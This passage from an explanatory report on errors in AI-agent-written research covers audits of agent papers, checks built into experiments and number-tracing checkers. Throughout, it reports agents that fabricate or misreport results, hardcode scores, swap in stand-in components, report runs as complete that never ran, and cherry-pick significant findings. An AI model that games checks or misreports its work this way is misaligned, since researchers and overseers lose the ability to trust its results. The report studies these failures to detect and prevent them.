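The reviewers mostly found problems that a careful reader can find without opening the code. Of the 49 reviews that questioned a fabricated claim, 63.3% noticed a contradiction within the paper and 4.1% noticed a mismatch between the paper and its code. In an example from Bianchi and colleagues, a reviewer noticed that a paper's text reported an R² (a measure of how well a model fits the data) of 0.0148 while its table reported 0.005. A hardcoded success rate of 85.5% produces no such contradiction if the agent copies it correctly into the paper.

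The models also differed widely in how critical they were. Gemini's average score was 4.23 and GPT-5's was 2.30. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its experiments were unfinished or that the authors had shown only the good results.

The 13.8% is a share of claims, and a reviewer can reject a paper without questioning each faulty number in it, so this figure doesn't show whether review kept the worst papers out. Chen and colleagues audited equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, but the conference rejected about four times as many as it accepted. Weighting the two groups to match that ratio suggests that about 77% of all complete submissions had at least one fabrication, compared with 59% of the accepted ones. Review may have lowered the share of papers with fabrications somewhat, if the difference is real and papers without code resemble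 those with it.

Human reviewers who see only the manuscript face the same difficulty. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six automated research systems the questions behind eight prize-winning papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The systems produced 45 manuscripts. Eight were under three pages long, and AI reviewers accepted 10 of the other 37. Each of those 10 then went to three human reviewers, who knew AI had written it.

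The human reviewers were much harsher and considered none of the systems' papers reliably ready for publication. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their roughly 30 reviews. This is not the share of papers with such claims, and an "unsupported" claim can be a conclusion that goes further than the evidence.

The results for one system suggest that reviewers cannot reliably tell from a manuscript whether its experiments were run. CycleResearcher only writes text and runs no experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers is invented. Yet reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate among the four systems that had any papers accepted. The rate for Agent Laboratory, which does run experiments, was 59%. If reviewers could tell whether an experiment had happened, CycleResearcher should have had the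 higher rate. However, each rate is based on a handful of papers, and Gaddipati and colleagues did not check the underlying experiments.

### Two papers without invented results

Closer supervision and a newer model can give a very different outcome. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question without seeing the original paper.

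They read the agents' code and the raw record of the model's calls, and found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. Each main agent delegated work to helper agents, and in five cases a helper invented or misreported a result. The main agents had been told to double-check the helpers' work, and they caught all five before the final draft. In one project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the paper's negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

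Most of the experts Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected worse. Seven of 11 thought the agent would select favourable results, and four thought it would misreport whether an experiment had succeeded.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drawn sweeping conclusions from the failures. One reviewer objected that a few unsuccessful signals could not show that no useful signal exists. Such a paper would mislead readers because its evidence is weak, even though the code did what the paper described.

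Two clean papers are weak evidence about the general rate. Even if 78% of such papers contained invented results, two papers would both be free of them about 5% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues also used a narrow definition of reward hacking, which required a marketable but unsupported result, whereas *FABSCORE* would count a wrong formula too. The five errors from the helper agents are perhaps the most useful finding, because they show that the main agent's check on its helpers was necessary and that it worked, at least on the known errors.

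### Papers by people

Chen and colleagues had no human-written papers for comparison, and invalid results were common long before AI wrote much research code. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. In research on predicting civil wars, several papers had claimed that complex models beat older statistical ones, but the advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. Their collection shows how far leakage has spread but not what share of papers have it, because nobody knows how many papers without leakage the same search would have covered.

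A replication project published in 2019 gives a rough idea of how often published results are invalid. It rebuilt methods from their descriptions, without the original code, and reproduced 162 of 255 papers (cited in Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *RECLAIM*). The share with invalid results is probably well below the remaining 36%, since a paper can also be impossible to reproduce because it leaves out a detail.

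For recent papers, the best comparison with *FABSCORE* is an AI audit of 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, reports 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had code, with a median of seven per paper. The audit rated 388 of the discrepancies medium or high in severity. Researchers checked 120 findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% incorrect or trivial.

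Most papers at a leading conference also differ from their code somewhere, so the 59.3% for accepted Agents4Science papers doesn't establish that AI authors are worse. But the two audits use different measures. Incomplete code was one of the most common discrepancies at NeurIPS, whereas *FABSCORE* would usually leave a claim unsettled if its code was incomplete. Many NeurIPS authors may also have used AI for their code, so the sample may not be a purely human baseline.

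Another audit went further and ran the experiments. In July 2026, SAI, a company whose founders include the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published its attempt to reproduce the 168 papers that ICML had selected for oral presentation out of 23,918 submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed 105 reproductions. It confirmed more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight of them. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Eight papers are 8% of 105 and 9% of 92.

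Some of the failures were real mismatches. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. Other failures had causes unrelated to whether the result was right, such as missing files, changed software and, for four papers, models that are no longer online. 程 warns against equating such failures with fraud.

A reproduction can also fail because of the auditing agent rather than the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents papers whose authors had released all the code, data and trained models needed, and the best agent reproduced the chosen result for 41% of them. Across the whole benchmark, unsuccessful attempts used an average of 29% of the computing budget, so agents often gave up early. Some of the papers may be wrong, and SAI may have used a better agent. But an audit using agents like these could fail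 to reproduce many papers even if all of them were correct.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers. The average number it found in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. AI coding tools spread over the same period, but the increase is poor evidence that AI-written code has made papers worse. More than half of all the errors were in mathematics and formulas, and papers may have become longer.

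Retractions and corrections are also a poor measure of how often these errors reach published papers. A notice can report a coding error without saying whether AI wrote the code, and a disputed paper may never receive a notice. *Position* (2025), which argues that machine learning conferences should publish refutations, lists prominent papers that other researchers publicly contested after acceptance. One of them, on privacy, won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022, before AI agents could run experiments.

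A better study would compare similar papers with and without AI-written code, using the same audit for both. Authors would need to disclose which code AI wrote and, ideally, keep the version from before they corrected it. With both versions, researchers could measure separately how often the AI-written code is wrong and how often authors miss the errors.

### When the checker is wrong

Any rate from an automated audit includes the checker's own errors. Let p be the true share of papers with an invalid result. The checker's *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of invalid papers that it flags, and its *specificity*, Sp, is the share of sound papers that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags is

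flagged = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp),

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose a checker flags 300 of 1,000 papers and has a sensitivity of 80%. The true share then depends mostly on its specificity.

| Specificity | True share of invalid papers | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 267 | 33 |
| 90% | 29% | 229 | 71 |
| 80% | 17% | 133 | 167 |
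| 75% | 9% | 73 | 227 |
| 70% | 0% | 0 | 300 |

If the checker's specificity is 75% instead of 90%, the same number of flagged papers gives an estimate of 9% instead of 29%. The estimate is this sensitive because most papers are sound, so wrongly flagging even a modest share of them produces many false flags.

Published evaluations more often report precision than specificity. In that case, the true number of errors is the number of flags times the precision, divided by the recall. According to 程, the GPT-5 checker found an average of 4.7 errors per paper, with a precision of 83.2%, and missed about 40% of real errors. The estimate is therefore

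4.7 × 0.832 / 0.6 ≈ 6.5 errors per paper.

Here the checker misses more errors than it falsely reports, so correcting for both raises the estimated number of errors. With a weaker checker, the correction could easily lower it. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, the best model found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its flags were correct. At those rates, 100 flags would correspond to about 29 real errors, of which the model would have caught about six. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so they don't show exactly how much checkers have improved.

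A checker that is accurate on single claims can still be unreliable on whole papers. The largest check of whole papers so far was a 19-day challenge run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Participants used coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. According to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people examined 35,908 claims in 2,226 papers. At least one claim was false or in dispute in 23% of the papers.

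That is about 16 claims per paper. If an agent wrongly disputes a sound claim with probability f, independently each time, the chance that it disputes at least one of 16 is

1 − (1 − f)^16.

For f = 1%, this is 15%. For f = 1.6%, it is 23%, so an agent that judged 98.4% of sound claims correctly could produce the challenge's entire figure from papers with no errors.

The 23% is best read as the share of papers that deserve a second look. Some of the claimed falsifications are probably real. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, and that some of the papers' authors have confirmed problems and begun corrections. But the recheck also disproved some of the falsifications, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

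Several of the confirmed problems were silent errors. One paper's code trained its model with a different loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) from the one in its theory. In another paper, the padding tokens used to fill short texts out to a standard length distorted the evaluation. Both papers had passed peer review at a leading conference. Neither finding shows whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

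## Checks built into the experiment

A research group can catch many silent errors before it draws conclusions, earlier than reviewers or automated audits could, if it builds checks into the experiment and uses only numbers that pass them. Each check misses some kinds of error, so the group needs several.

### Crashes, counts and file identity

The easiest check is to let the program crash. Without the `try` block, the loop that scores the deception classifier stops at the first transcript it cannot parse, and it produces no score to report until somebody fixes the parser. This exposes exceptions that the code would otherwise swallow, but invented data, leaks and wrong formulas usually raise no exception.

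An *assertion* turns some of those faults into crashes. It is a line of code that makes Python stop with an error if a given condition doesn't hold.

```python
assert file_hash("test.jsonl") == EXPECTED_HASH
# ... score the transcripts ...
assert total == 1000, f"scored {total} of 1000"
assert defaults_used == 0
```

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character in the file changes. If the group records the hash when it receives the data, the first assertion detects whether an agent has since shortened, edited or replaced the test file. The second stops the version of the loop that skips 200 transcripts before it reports the false 77.5%, because `total` is 800 instead of 1,000. It does not stop the version that labels those transcripts "deceptive", because the total is still 1,000. Only the third assertion catches that version, and only if the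 code counts its default answers. All three assertions must be outside any `try` block, because `except Exception` also catches failed assertions.

Similar checks work on data from online services. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes software that checks each result before the agent uses it. For a list of records, the length must match the total the service reports, no record may repeat, and every record must fit the requested filter. The length check would catch a service that reports success but returns only 400 of 10,000 transcripts.

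Assertions like these cannot detect wrong labels. A program can also open the real file, pass the hash check and then train on fake transcripts.

### Known answers and trivial baselines

A known-answer test runs the code on an input whose correct output is certain. The scoring function must return 100% if the group gives it the 1,000 true labels as predictions, and 0% if the group gives it the reversed labels. The faulty comparison from the first section, which checks every prediction against every label, returns 50% both times. To test the training code, the group can add a made-up word to every deceptive transcript. A working program should then score close to 100%. If it still scores 70%, the classifier probably isn't learning from the text and labels the group intended.

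Some tools check for faulty training automatically. TrainCheck infers rules from healthy training runs and checks new runs against them. According to *torchtest2*, it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, though most of the 20 errors were in distributed training, compilers and frameworks. Such a tool may well miss leaked data, since training on leaked data looks healthy.

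A trivial baseline can also have a known answer. If half the transcripts are deceptive, flagging every one must score exactly 50%, so a baseline of 44% would reveal that the code had skipped transcripts. The baseline also helps readers interpret the main result. If only 5% of transcripts were deceptive, calling all of them honest would score 95%. But a baseline can't expose an inflated score, because an invented 85% would still beat 50%.

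### Shuffling the training labels

A shuffled-label test checks whether the score depends on what the classifier learned from its training labels. The group reassigns the 8,000 training labels at random, leaves the test labels alone and reruns the whole program. There is nothing useful left to learn, so accuracy on the 1,000 test transcripts should be near 50%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

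A score of 58% would be five standard deviations above the 50% expected from guessing. That would happen by chance less than once in a million runs, so the program must be getting some answers another way. If it knows a share s of the test answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, and 58% corresponds to s = 16%, or 160 leaked answers. A stand-in classifier that receives the correct label would still score about 85%, and an accuracy typed into the code would also stay at about 85%.

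The test can also expose default labels. In the running example, 150 of the 200 defaults are right and the shuffled classifier gets about 400 of the other 800 right, so total accuracy is about 55% instead of the 50% expected by chance. The test would miss defaults that were right only half the time.

Shuffling the training labels does not reveal twins shared by the training and test sets. With 300 twins among 1,000 test examples, the classifier scored 79% instead of 70% by looking up the twins' labels. After the shuffle, each training twin has a random label, so the lookup is right for about 150 of the 300. The classifier guesses about 350 of the other 700 correctly, so it scores 50% overall, the same as chance. The check misses this leak because the leak depends on the training labels, which the shuffle scrambles. It misses file names that begin with "flag" for the same reason.

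Splitting the data by source catches near-duplicate transcripts shared between the training and test sets. The group puts all transcripts from one user, or with nearly the same answer, into the same set and trains again. If accuracy falls from 79% to 70%, the near-duplicates had raised it by nine points. The split works only if the group has identified the right source. If hundreds of users received the same stock answer, splitting by user can still leave it in both sets. *bioLeak* (2026), a tool for biomedical data, therefore runs separate checks by retraining on shuffled labels, searching for near-duplicates and looking for single inputs that predict the label suspiciously well.

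In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a score of 0.793 on brain recordings fell to an average of 0.502 over 100 shuffles of the labels, with a spread of 0.010. On another dataset, where the researchers shuffled labels by participant, the average was 0.503 but the spread was 0.073, so a shuffled score of 0.58 would not be unusual. The figure of 1.6 points assumes 1,000 independent answers, and a test set with many recordings from a few people has far fewer.

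A classifier can pass a shuffled-label check even if it has memorised samples. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of language models to detect when the models were about to leak confidential text. With shuffled labels, the classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on leaks of system prompts, where 0.5 is chance. The paper concludes that its classifiers had not memorised specific samples, but classifiers that had memorised training samples with near-copies in the test set would also have scored 0.5 after a shuffle. The paper's separate tests on unseen content and unseen attacks are better evidence on that point.

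### Sealed test data and a written plan

A sealed held-out set is test data that the agent cannot read, scored by code that the agent cannot access. The agent submits its classifier, and the group receives one score. This prevents special-casing, edits to the scoring script and picking the best of many test scores, as long as nobody asks for a second score after seeing the first. The agent must be locked out of both the data and the script, because *RewardHackingAgents* found that locking the scoring alone left leakage possible. *AutoResearchClaw* also cuts off network access while an experiment runs, so that the code can't download finished results. A sealed set drawn at random from the same 10,000 transcripts still contains twins.

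The remaining check is a written plan that lists every run, the main metric and the rule for success. The group saves the plan and its hash before the first run. Afterwards, a script checks the completed runs against the plan. The script must not take its list of runs from the program that launched them. One agent's checker did this and reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four had never started.

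The plan also limits how far an agent can search for a result. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to show that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and it found a significant association (p = 0.0006). They told the other to find no association, and it found none (p = 0.855). Both agents had to use defensible methods, and a reader who saw only one of the analyses would have little reason to object.

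A plan is useful only if the group reports everything in it, because reporting only the predictions that held would make the results look far more impressive than they were. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, registered 177 predictions and reports what happened to each: 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored.

An agent may depart from the plan even when told to follow it. In BaitBench, a written rule against shortcuts lowered reward hacking by only about six points. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent helping staff compare product versions sometimes suggested dropping data from unfavourable days. The constraints on the agent held only where its output passed through code that the team controlled.

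| Failure | Check that exposes it | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped transcripts | Count of scored items | Shuffled labels |
| Default labels | Stopping on error; count of defaults | Count of scored items |
| Invented transcripts | File hash; sealed set of real transcripts | Shuffled labels |
| Stand-in classifier or typed-in score | Shuffled labels; sealed set | Count of scored items |
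| Predictions compared with the wrong labels | Known-answer test | Shuffled labels |
| Twins in training and test sets | Split by source | Shuffled labels |
| File names that reveal the label | Sealed set without those names | Shuffled labels; split by source |
| Special-casing or edited scoring | Sealed set with outside scoring | Trivial baseline |
| Best of many variants | Sealed set; written plan | A single shuffled run |
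| Runs that never started | Count against the plan | Count against launched runs |

### When the agent writes its own checks

These checks are also code, and the same agent often writes them. An agent that misunderstands how PyTorch compares a column with a list may write the faulty scoring function and then a test that expects 0.5 from it. The shuffled-label test would not catch this error, because the function returns 50% for everything and therefore passes.

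Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing the code affects the tests a language model writes in general programming. They collected faulty solutions to Python tasks from five models and asked each model to write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. When the model could see the code, asking it to reason step by step or verify its own tests did not close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 7,789 tests with self-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, and the smaller set found more faults.

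A fresh model is therefore better than the original conversation, but it still missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had deliberately kept hard-to-detect faults, and stronger models would probably find more of them. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise found that deriving the expected answers from the specification helps, but somebody still has to confirm them.

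Before any experiment code exists, someone other than the agent can write a short list of checks into the plan with their expected values, such as 1,000 items, a score of 50% for the baseline and 100% for perfect predictions. A group can go further by writing and testing the code for loading, splitting and scoring once, as a fixed template, so that the agent supplies only the model. The AI Scientist's use of templates may explain why *FABSCORE* found no fabricated data in that system's papers. However, any fault in the template will affect every experiment that uses it.

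### Experiments with no known answer

Suppose the group wants to measure how often a chatbot deceives its users. It runs 500 conversations, and a second model, the judge, decides whether each one contains a deception. The judge's service is down, so the agent writes a stand-in that always answers "no". The program reports 0 deceptions in 500 conversations, which by a common rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3/500, or 0.6%. The result looks reassuring and precise. Counting the judged conversations would not reveal the error, because the count would be correct, and neither would repeating the experiment, because the answer would be the same.

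In a fully automatic run, *AutoResearchClaw* compared eight ways of choosing a model from small samples, and all eight came out with a bias of exactly zero. Its number check accepted the paper because the zeros were in the logs. In another run, a person told the system to check whether the methods gave different results, and in that run they did differ.

The group can test the judge by mixing in 50 conversations with scripted lies and 50 scripted honest conversations. A working judge flags most of the lies and few of the honest conversations. The constant stand-in flags none, and one that answers "deceptive" at random 12% of the time flags about six of each. Scripted lies may be easier to spot than real ones, so a judge that passes is running and roughly competent, but the deception rate it reports for real conversations may still be inaccurate.

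Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give the general argument for such controls. The strength of a convincing result as evidence is the ratio

Pr(convincing result | effect is real) / Pr(convincing result | no effect),

and most of the uncertainty is in the denominator. If a real effect looks convincing 90% of the time and a single analysis of pure noise does so 2% of the time, the ratio is 45. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, noise succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%, and the ratio falls to about 3. The control therefore has to go through the whole procedure, including the choice of what to report.

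Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, ran such a control on four frontier agents. They gave the agents simulated data with no effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, while a valid test would do so 5% of the time. An agent with the 54% error rate would be less than twice as likely to report a significant result when there is an effect as when there is none, even if it never missed a real effect. The agents' own statistical corrections did not solve the problem.

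A group can restart an AI agent, which it cannot do with a person, so one remedy is to rerun the agent on random parts of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. If it picks that analysis twice as often when the result looks favourable as it does overall, a reported p-value of 0.03 is corrected to about 0.06. In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings close to 5%, but it required many extra runs.

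*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends a written plan for studies whose subjects are language models, because researchers can try many combinations of model, prompt and sampling settings and choose which results to report. For the deception study, the plan should also specify the judge in advance.

### Evidence from agent-run research

Much of the literature on these checks is advice. In *PRAISE*, Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues (2026) tell scientists who don't program to look for duplicates across the training and test sets. Fa and Culjak want researchers to make a serious attempt to disprove every claim. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither paper measures how many errors its suggestion prevents. There appears to be no published count of the silent errors that shuffling the labels or splitting the data by source catches in agents' machine learning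 experiments.

The best measurements of such checks come from brain imaging. In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model agent write an analysis plan, which their software froze before reading any outcome data. Ordinary code then checked five requirements, such as enough participants and replication in a second dataset, to determine whether the agent could report the finding. They tested this on 150 claims with a deliberate flaw, including 42 with shuffled diagnoses. Their system accepted at most 3% of the claims, and none under its strictest standard, while language model judges and simple statistical rules accepted 23% to 38%.

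The judges did worst when the patients and healthy people had mostly been scanned at different sites, so that a difference between scanners could look like an effect of disease. They accepted most of these claims even though they could see how closely site and diagnosis were linked. This is a good reason to let code decide whether to accept such claims.

Wei and colleagues designed the flaws to violate the same requirements that their code checks, which makes the near-zero error rate less impressive. The results on fresh data are more informative. Of the claims the system had confirmed, 25% passed all five requirements again, compared with 3% of those it had withheld. The strictest standard also withheld 59% of the claims supported by earlier literature. Most of these failed to replicate in the second dataset, so some may be false, but a group that adopts such rules will probably lose some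 real findings.

The system in *AutoResearchClaw* records every measured value in a registry and checks the numbers in each paper against it. In a test, 3 of 10 papers met the bar for acceptance with the registry. Without it, 5 did, but 3 of those 5 contained values that no run had measured. The sample is small, but it shows that removing a check can make an agent's work look better.

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a contract that fixed the data size, required components and metrics for each of 30 reproductions. One step searched for the real dataset and blocked synthetic data. If the program ran out of memory, the agent could process fewer images at a time but not shrink them. Even so, 17 of the 30 runs contained a shortcut or stopped early. In one, a text generator would not run, so the agent replaced it with a lookup of exact matches, and the metrics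 still agreed. The full system's average quality score was 44.2. It fell by 5.5 points without the check on the experiment's logic and by 0.7 points without the check on the numbers.

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, reports the most dramatic result, but its evidence is the weakest. An agent given only written instructions claimed success on all eight tasks, but the tracking software had no record of a run for any of them. With checks before and after each run, seven tasks had a verified record and the system blocked the eighth. However, each task ran only once, and the first agent was not required to log its runs, so the missing records are unsurprising. The checks also confirm mainly that a run finished and saved its files, so they would have passed a classifier that the faulty comparison scored at 50%.

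## Audits of finished work

A research group can build checks into its own experiment, but a reviewer or rival laboratory usually sees the work only after it is finished, when it is too late to restrict access to the test set or record a count that the code omitted. An auditor can still read the paper, inspect the code and traces behind it, match each reported number to the run that produced it, or rerun the experiment.

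| Way of checking | What the auditor needs | Cost | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | The paper | Lowest | Contradictions between text and tables, impossible values | A believable number with no run behind it |
| Reading code and traces | All the code and a complete trace | Minutes for an AI auditor, far longer for a person | Hardcoded scores, test data in the training set, discarded runs | Faults buried in long programs, anything the trace leaves out |
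| Tracing each number | The paper and the saved result files | Very low once the software exists | Numbers taken from the wrong run or model | A faulty run whose score the paper copied correctly |
| Running the work again | Code, data and often graphics processors | From about $12 for an agent's attempt to about $750 for a check by people | Results that the code does not produce | Any fault that the rerun repeats |

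Rerunning an experiment misses many silent errors, even though it takes the most resources and sounds the most rigorous. If twins of training examples in the test set raised the deception classifier's accuracy from 70% to 79%, rerunning the same code on the same data will give 79% again.

### What code and traces add

Luo and colleagues measured how much it helps an auditor to see more than the paper. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check research projects for one particular fault at a time. They prepared 200 cases for each of four faults, using projects by The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. Half the cases had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

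| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with traces and code | Sound cases wrongly flagged with traces and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With only the paper to read, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. Seeing more than the paper helped most with leakage, partly because of how the researchers built those cases. The two systems rarely or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers planted these faults by hand. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the traces to match.

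In the deception experiment, the equivalent would be a script that trains on all 10,000 transcripts while the paper says 8,000. An auditor couldn't detect this from the paper alone but could see it in one line of the script. No single line would show that the training and test sets contain near-identical chatbot answers, so an auditor would probably find that kind of leak much less often than 80% of the time. The auditor had also been told which fault to look for. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old and fairly small model, and current models would very likely do better.

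The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If an auditor with these error rates checked a sound paper for all four faults, and its mistakes were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73 ≈ 77%.

Its mistakes are probably related, which would lower the figure, but someone would still have to check a great many flags. The experiment also added the traces and the code at the same time, so the table can't show which helped more.

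### A code audit at Agents4Science

The Agents4Science conference had Claude Code write audit reports on submitted code. For example, one *Code Audit Report* (2025) covers submission 284, which described a system that writes fabricated papers to test whether AI reviewers accept them. The report contains a summary, a risk level, a list of red flags with the file and line for each, an estimate of whether the code can reproduce the paper, and questions for the authors.

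The report rated the risk as high and called two of its flags critical. One was well founded, because the submitted files contained no results, only a link to an anonymous website that could change or disappear. The report also noted that no script computed the paper's acceptance rates, such as 67.0%, from the raw reviews.

The other critical flag was wrong. Claude Code objected that the program used models that did not exist, including "gpt-5" and "o3". GPT-5 was one of the conference's three AI reviewers. The report is dated October 2025 but describes OpenAI's models "as of January 2025", so Claude Code probably relied on outdated training data and did not look up the names. It also listed the system's invented experiments as a red flag, though it acknowledged that inventing them was the point of the research.

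The authors could have cleared up the question about model names in a sentence, and the request for raw results was one any reviewer should make, so the report is more useful as a list of questions than as a verdict. A single report isn't enough to tell how often such audits are wrong. Claude Code was far more precise in *FABSCORE*, where experts confirmed nearly all the fabrications it flagged, perhaps because it flagged them by comparing a paper with its own files. Bianchi and colleagues attribute the conference's decisions to the AI and human reviews and do not mention the code audits.

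### Tracing a number step by step

A plain search of an agent's files can find a number even when it has been misattributed, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around each number. The checker works in five steps and uses ordinary code rather than a language model.

1. **Collect the numbers.** The checker extracts decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation from the paper, and evaluates those with at least two significant digits. With each number it keeps the surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
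2. **Match the value.** It searches the result files and logs for values that round to the reported number. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number in those does not show that an experiment produced it. It also sets aside large blocks of raw data.
3. **Score the context.** For each match, it counts the words that the paper's context shares with the entry's label and file path.
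4. **Try decoys.** It repeats the search and the scoring with ten slightly different values.
5. **Give a verdict.** It certifies the number if the context score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy. Otherwise it calls the number "unattributed" if the value is in the files and "untraced" if it is not.

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E the set of words attached to the entry, the context score is

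score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where the bars mean the number of words in a set. The top of the fraction counts shared words, and the bottom lowers the score of long contexts that would overlap with almost anything. With 20 words around the number and six attached to the entry, three shared words give a score of 0.14 and two give 0.09, so this number would need three.

One paper reported that an entropy, a measure of disorder in a quantum system, rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the files matched this number. The better match, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", had a value of 0.87487 and a context score of 0.38. None of the decoy values, which ran from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, scored as high. The checker certified the number, and the human annotator had independently traced it to the same result.

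Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of one of its methods. A plain search would have accepted the number because it matched 24 entries. But the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. The annotator had labelled the number as coming from the wrong source.

The decoys protect against coincidental matches. When the researchers tested deliberately altered numbers, a plain search accepted most of them, the context score alone would have accepted 18.9%, and the full checker certified 1.3%.

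### Why "not certified" does not mean false

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, human annotators could trace 78 to the right result (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers had fixed the checker's thresholds before anyone labelled a number. The checker did equally well on papers set aside for a final test, where annotators could trace 27 of 29 certified numbers.

However, the checker certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace. The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that it had missed. For 13, it found the right entry but scored it slightly too low, typically because the sentence listed several numbers and the extra words reduced the overlap. For another 18, it scored a different entry higher, often a line in a log. The remaining six came from dense tables of similar results, where decoys matched just as well.

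On the final test papers, the checker certified about 23% of the numbers, and an estimated 57% of the rest were also traceable. In a paper with 100 numbers, a reader who treated the 77 uncertified ones as false would be wrong about roughly 44. A person needs to check any uncertified number, and the lack of certification is only weak evidence about the writer's honesty.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same text, the three best matches for each number and the annotators' written guide. The model recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The checker accepted 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. Among numbers not used in tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable. An auditor could therefore use the checker to certify numbers and the model to decide which of the rest a person should examine first.

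A certified number may still be wrong, because the checker confirms which run it came from but not that the run measured what it should have.

### Linking claims to evidence while writing

An auditor would have less to reconstruct if the system that wrote the paper recorded the source of each claim. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system from Google that does this. Before writing the paper, the system drafts a summary that links every factual claim to a log line, a score file, a reference or another stored item. Ordinary code checks that each item exists and that the main score matches. A language model then looks for exaggeration and contradictions, and the system rewrites or drops unsupported claims. Another check compares the finished draft with its sources.

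Meng and colleagues report that 627 of 639 numbers in the system's papers (98.1%) agreed with the log line their tag pointed to, but their test counts differences of up to 5% as agreement. If the deception paper gave 73%, the best of three seeds, as their mean, and the tag pointed to the correct mean of 70.0%, the number would pass because the gap is 4.3% of the logged value. Tags can also point to the wrong experiment, which comparing the two values would not reveal. The system removes the tags from the final paper, so readers need the intermediate files to follow them.

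The team that designed ScientistOne also designed an audit comparing 15 of the system's papers with 15 from each of four other systems. The method description matched the code in 14 of ScientistOne's papers, against 3 to 12 for each of the other systems. In ScientistOne's one mismatch, the paper described a search guided by a language model, but the code contained a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

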